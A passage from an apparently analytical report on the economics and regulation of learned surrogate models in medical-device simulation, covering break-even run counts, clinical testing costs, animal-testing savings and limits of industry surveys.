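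**Liability.** None of the published figures measures concern about liability directly. The closest is SimScale's category of compliance and intellectual property concerns, at 35%. A manufacturer whose device injured someone would probably find it easier to defend a method that most of its competitors also use. The requirement for human review could reflect concern about liability, but it could equally reflect doubts about accuracy. DeepVessel reached the market despite the liability risk, though that risk may have deterred other companies from trying.

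### When a network pays for itself

A learned model saves computing time only after enough runs to repay its training. If developers use n solver runs as training data, the number of runs needed to break even is:

N = (n × solver time + training time) / (solver time − prediction time)

In Dovelos's tests on the ablation electrode, the solver took 0.7 seconds and the neural operator took 0.27. Checking the answer took about 1.1 seconds in either case, so the neural operator reduced the total from 1.8 seconds to 1.4. Training took about two hours, or 7,200 seconds. At 0.4 seconds saved per run, the neural operator needs 18,000 runs to save as much time as training took. Few design teams would do that many runs soon. SimScale's respondents evaluated an average of 56 design variants per programme when they used AI, so at one run per variant, 18,000 runs would cover more than 320 programmes.

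| Learned model | Main cost before first use | Saving per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovelos, neural operator | 2 hours of training | 0.4 seconds | About 18,000 |
| Dovelos, reduced-order network with two inputs | 64 solver runs, 1 second of training | Nearly a whole solver run | About 65 |
| Zhou and colleagues, atrial network | 308,700 solver runs, plus training | Nearly a whole solver run | More than 308,700 |

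The reduced-order network almost immediately saves more computation than its training used. Within its training range, it was also far more accurate than the neural operator. A company with a narrow, repetitive problem could therefore gain a lot from a simple learned model, even if a more flexible one would never save enough computation to make up for its training.

The earlier estimate that the atrial network breaks even after about 309 patients assumed 1,000 maps per patient. If a planner only paces each heart from nine sites, the network breaks even after 34,300 patients. If the planner also tries 1,000 versions of the uncertain inputs from each site, each patient requires 9,000 runs and the network breaks even at the 35th patient. The count starts again whenever the developer replaces the solver and generates new training data.

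Computing time is also only part of the work. In one study mentioned earlier, operators needed about 17 minutes to build a model of an atrium. Nine solver runs at a minute each would bring the total to 26 minutes, so replacing the solver with an instant network would save only about a third of the time. With 9,000 runs, the solver would need more than six days, and the 17 minutes would hardly matter. The time spent building models may help explain why SimScale (2025) found that nearly all engineering leaders expected AI to raise productivity but only 3% were seeing high gains.

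During a procedure, the wait for each result matters more than the total. If a doctor wanted ten new activation maps after a burn, the solver would take ten minutes and the network about a millisecond. That speed matters less for a plan that the hospital prepares the day before.

Computing costs much less than clinical testing. The 308,700 atrial simulations took about 5,100 hours of graphics processor time, which would cost around $10,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Testing an ablation planner on 260 patients would cost $2.6 million at an assumed $10,000 each.

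A solver-based planner needs that clinical study too, so the added cost of using a network depends on how much of the study the company would have to repeat. If the regulator accepts a comparison with the validated solver on 3,000 simulated hearts, the extra 27,000 runs would cost about $900 at the same price. If the regulator wants a new clinical study, the company might have to spend the $2.6 million again. Because the rules are unclear, a company that cannot tell which cost it would face has good reason to keep its solver.

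### What caution costs

Supporters of simulation argue that delay harms patients too. According to KPMG, a simulated trial called VICTRE, which compared two kinds of breast imaging, needed about a third of the resources of a comparable trial on people and took under two years instead of four. Simulation can also shorten a fatigue test on an implant from weeks or months to a few days.

If a new device would prevent 50 deaths a year, delaying it by two years results in 100 preventable deaths. Those patients are hard to identify, and nobody files adverse event reports for them. A company that releases a faulty device, however, may face lawsuits and a recall. Companies and regulators therefore have an incentive to be more cautious than patients might want.

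Slow adoption also harms animals. *An open source statistical web application for validation and analysis* notes that simulation can reduce and sometimes replace animal experiments. Regulators already accept this for some models fitted to data. QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) models estimate a chemical's toxicity from its structure, based on what is known about other chemicals. According to KPMG, European rules encourage companies to use them, and one guideline on drug impurities that might damage DNA allows two such models, used together, to rule out the need for further tests.

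This shows that regulators sometimes accept models that aren't based on physical equations. The question may have to be narrow, though, since these models only need to predict whether an impurity is likely to damage DNA. Heart devices are a harder case because researchers still need animal measurements to validate the simulations, so a learned model would save animals only if companies could reuse it for many later designs.

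Most of these savings come from simulation itself, so a company can get them with a conventional solver. Choosing a solver over a network often adds just a few hours or days of computing. This is a serious drawback only when the solver is too slow to do the job at all.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Survey respondents can choose only from the reasons listed. SimScale's published list of barriers doesn't include accuracy, so an engineer who thought the predictions were unreliable would have had to pick something else. Rescale's survey included "trust and accuracy" as an option, and 41% of respondents chose it.

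Managers may also find it easier to blame unclear regulations than to admit that their company lacks skilled staff or sees no profit in the change. In AABME's *Visualize MED*, Reiterer, an industry speaker, called for more worked examples that include the economics, so that management would invest. This suggests some of the resistance is financial, even when companies give a technical explanation.

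The samples are also small or selective. Rescale's 3% in life sciences is about five people. KPMG chose its interviewees for their involvement in the field, and NAFEMS members already work with simulation. Companies that looked at learned models once and lost interest are probably missing from all these surveys.

Companies' actual practices would be better evidence of why adoption is slow than the reasons they give. CMAC's *Digital Tools in CMC Survey*, which covers drug manufacturing, has separate questions about tools used for internal decisions and tools used in regulatory submissions. Device makers could answer the same questions about learned models. If they used the models freely in-house but kept them out of submissions, regulation would be the likely obstacle. If they avoided them in both places, the reason would more likely be accuracy, skills or the small savings.
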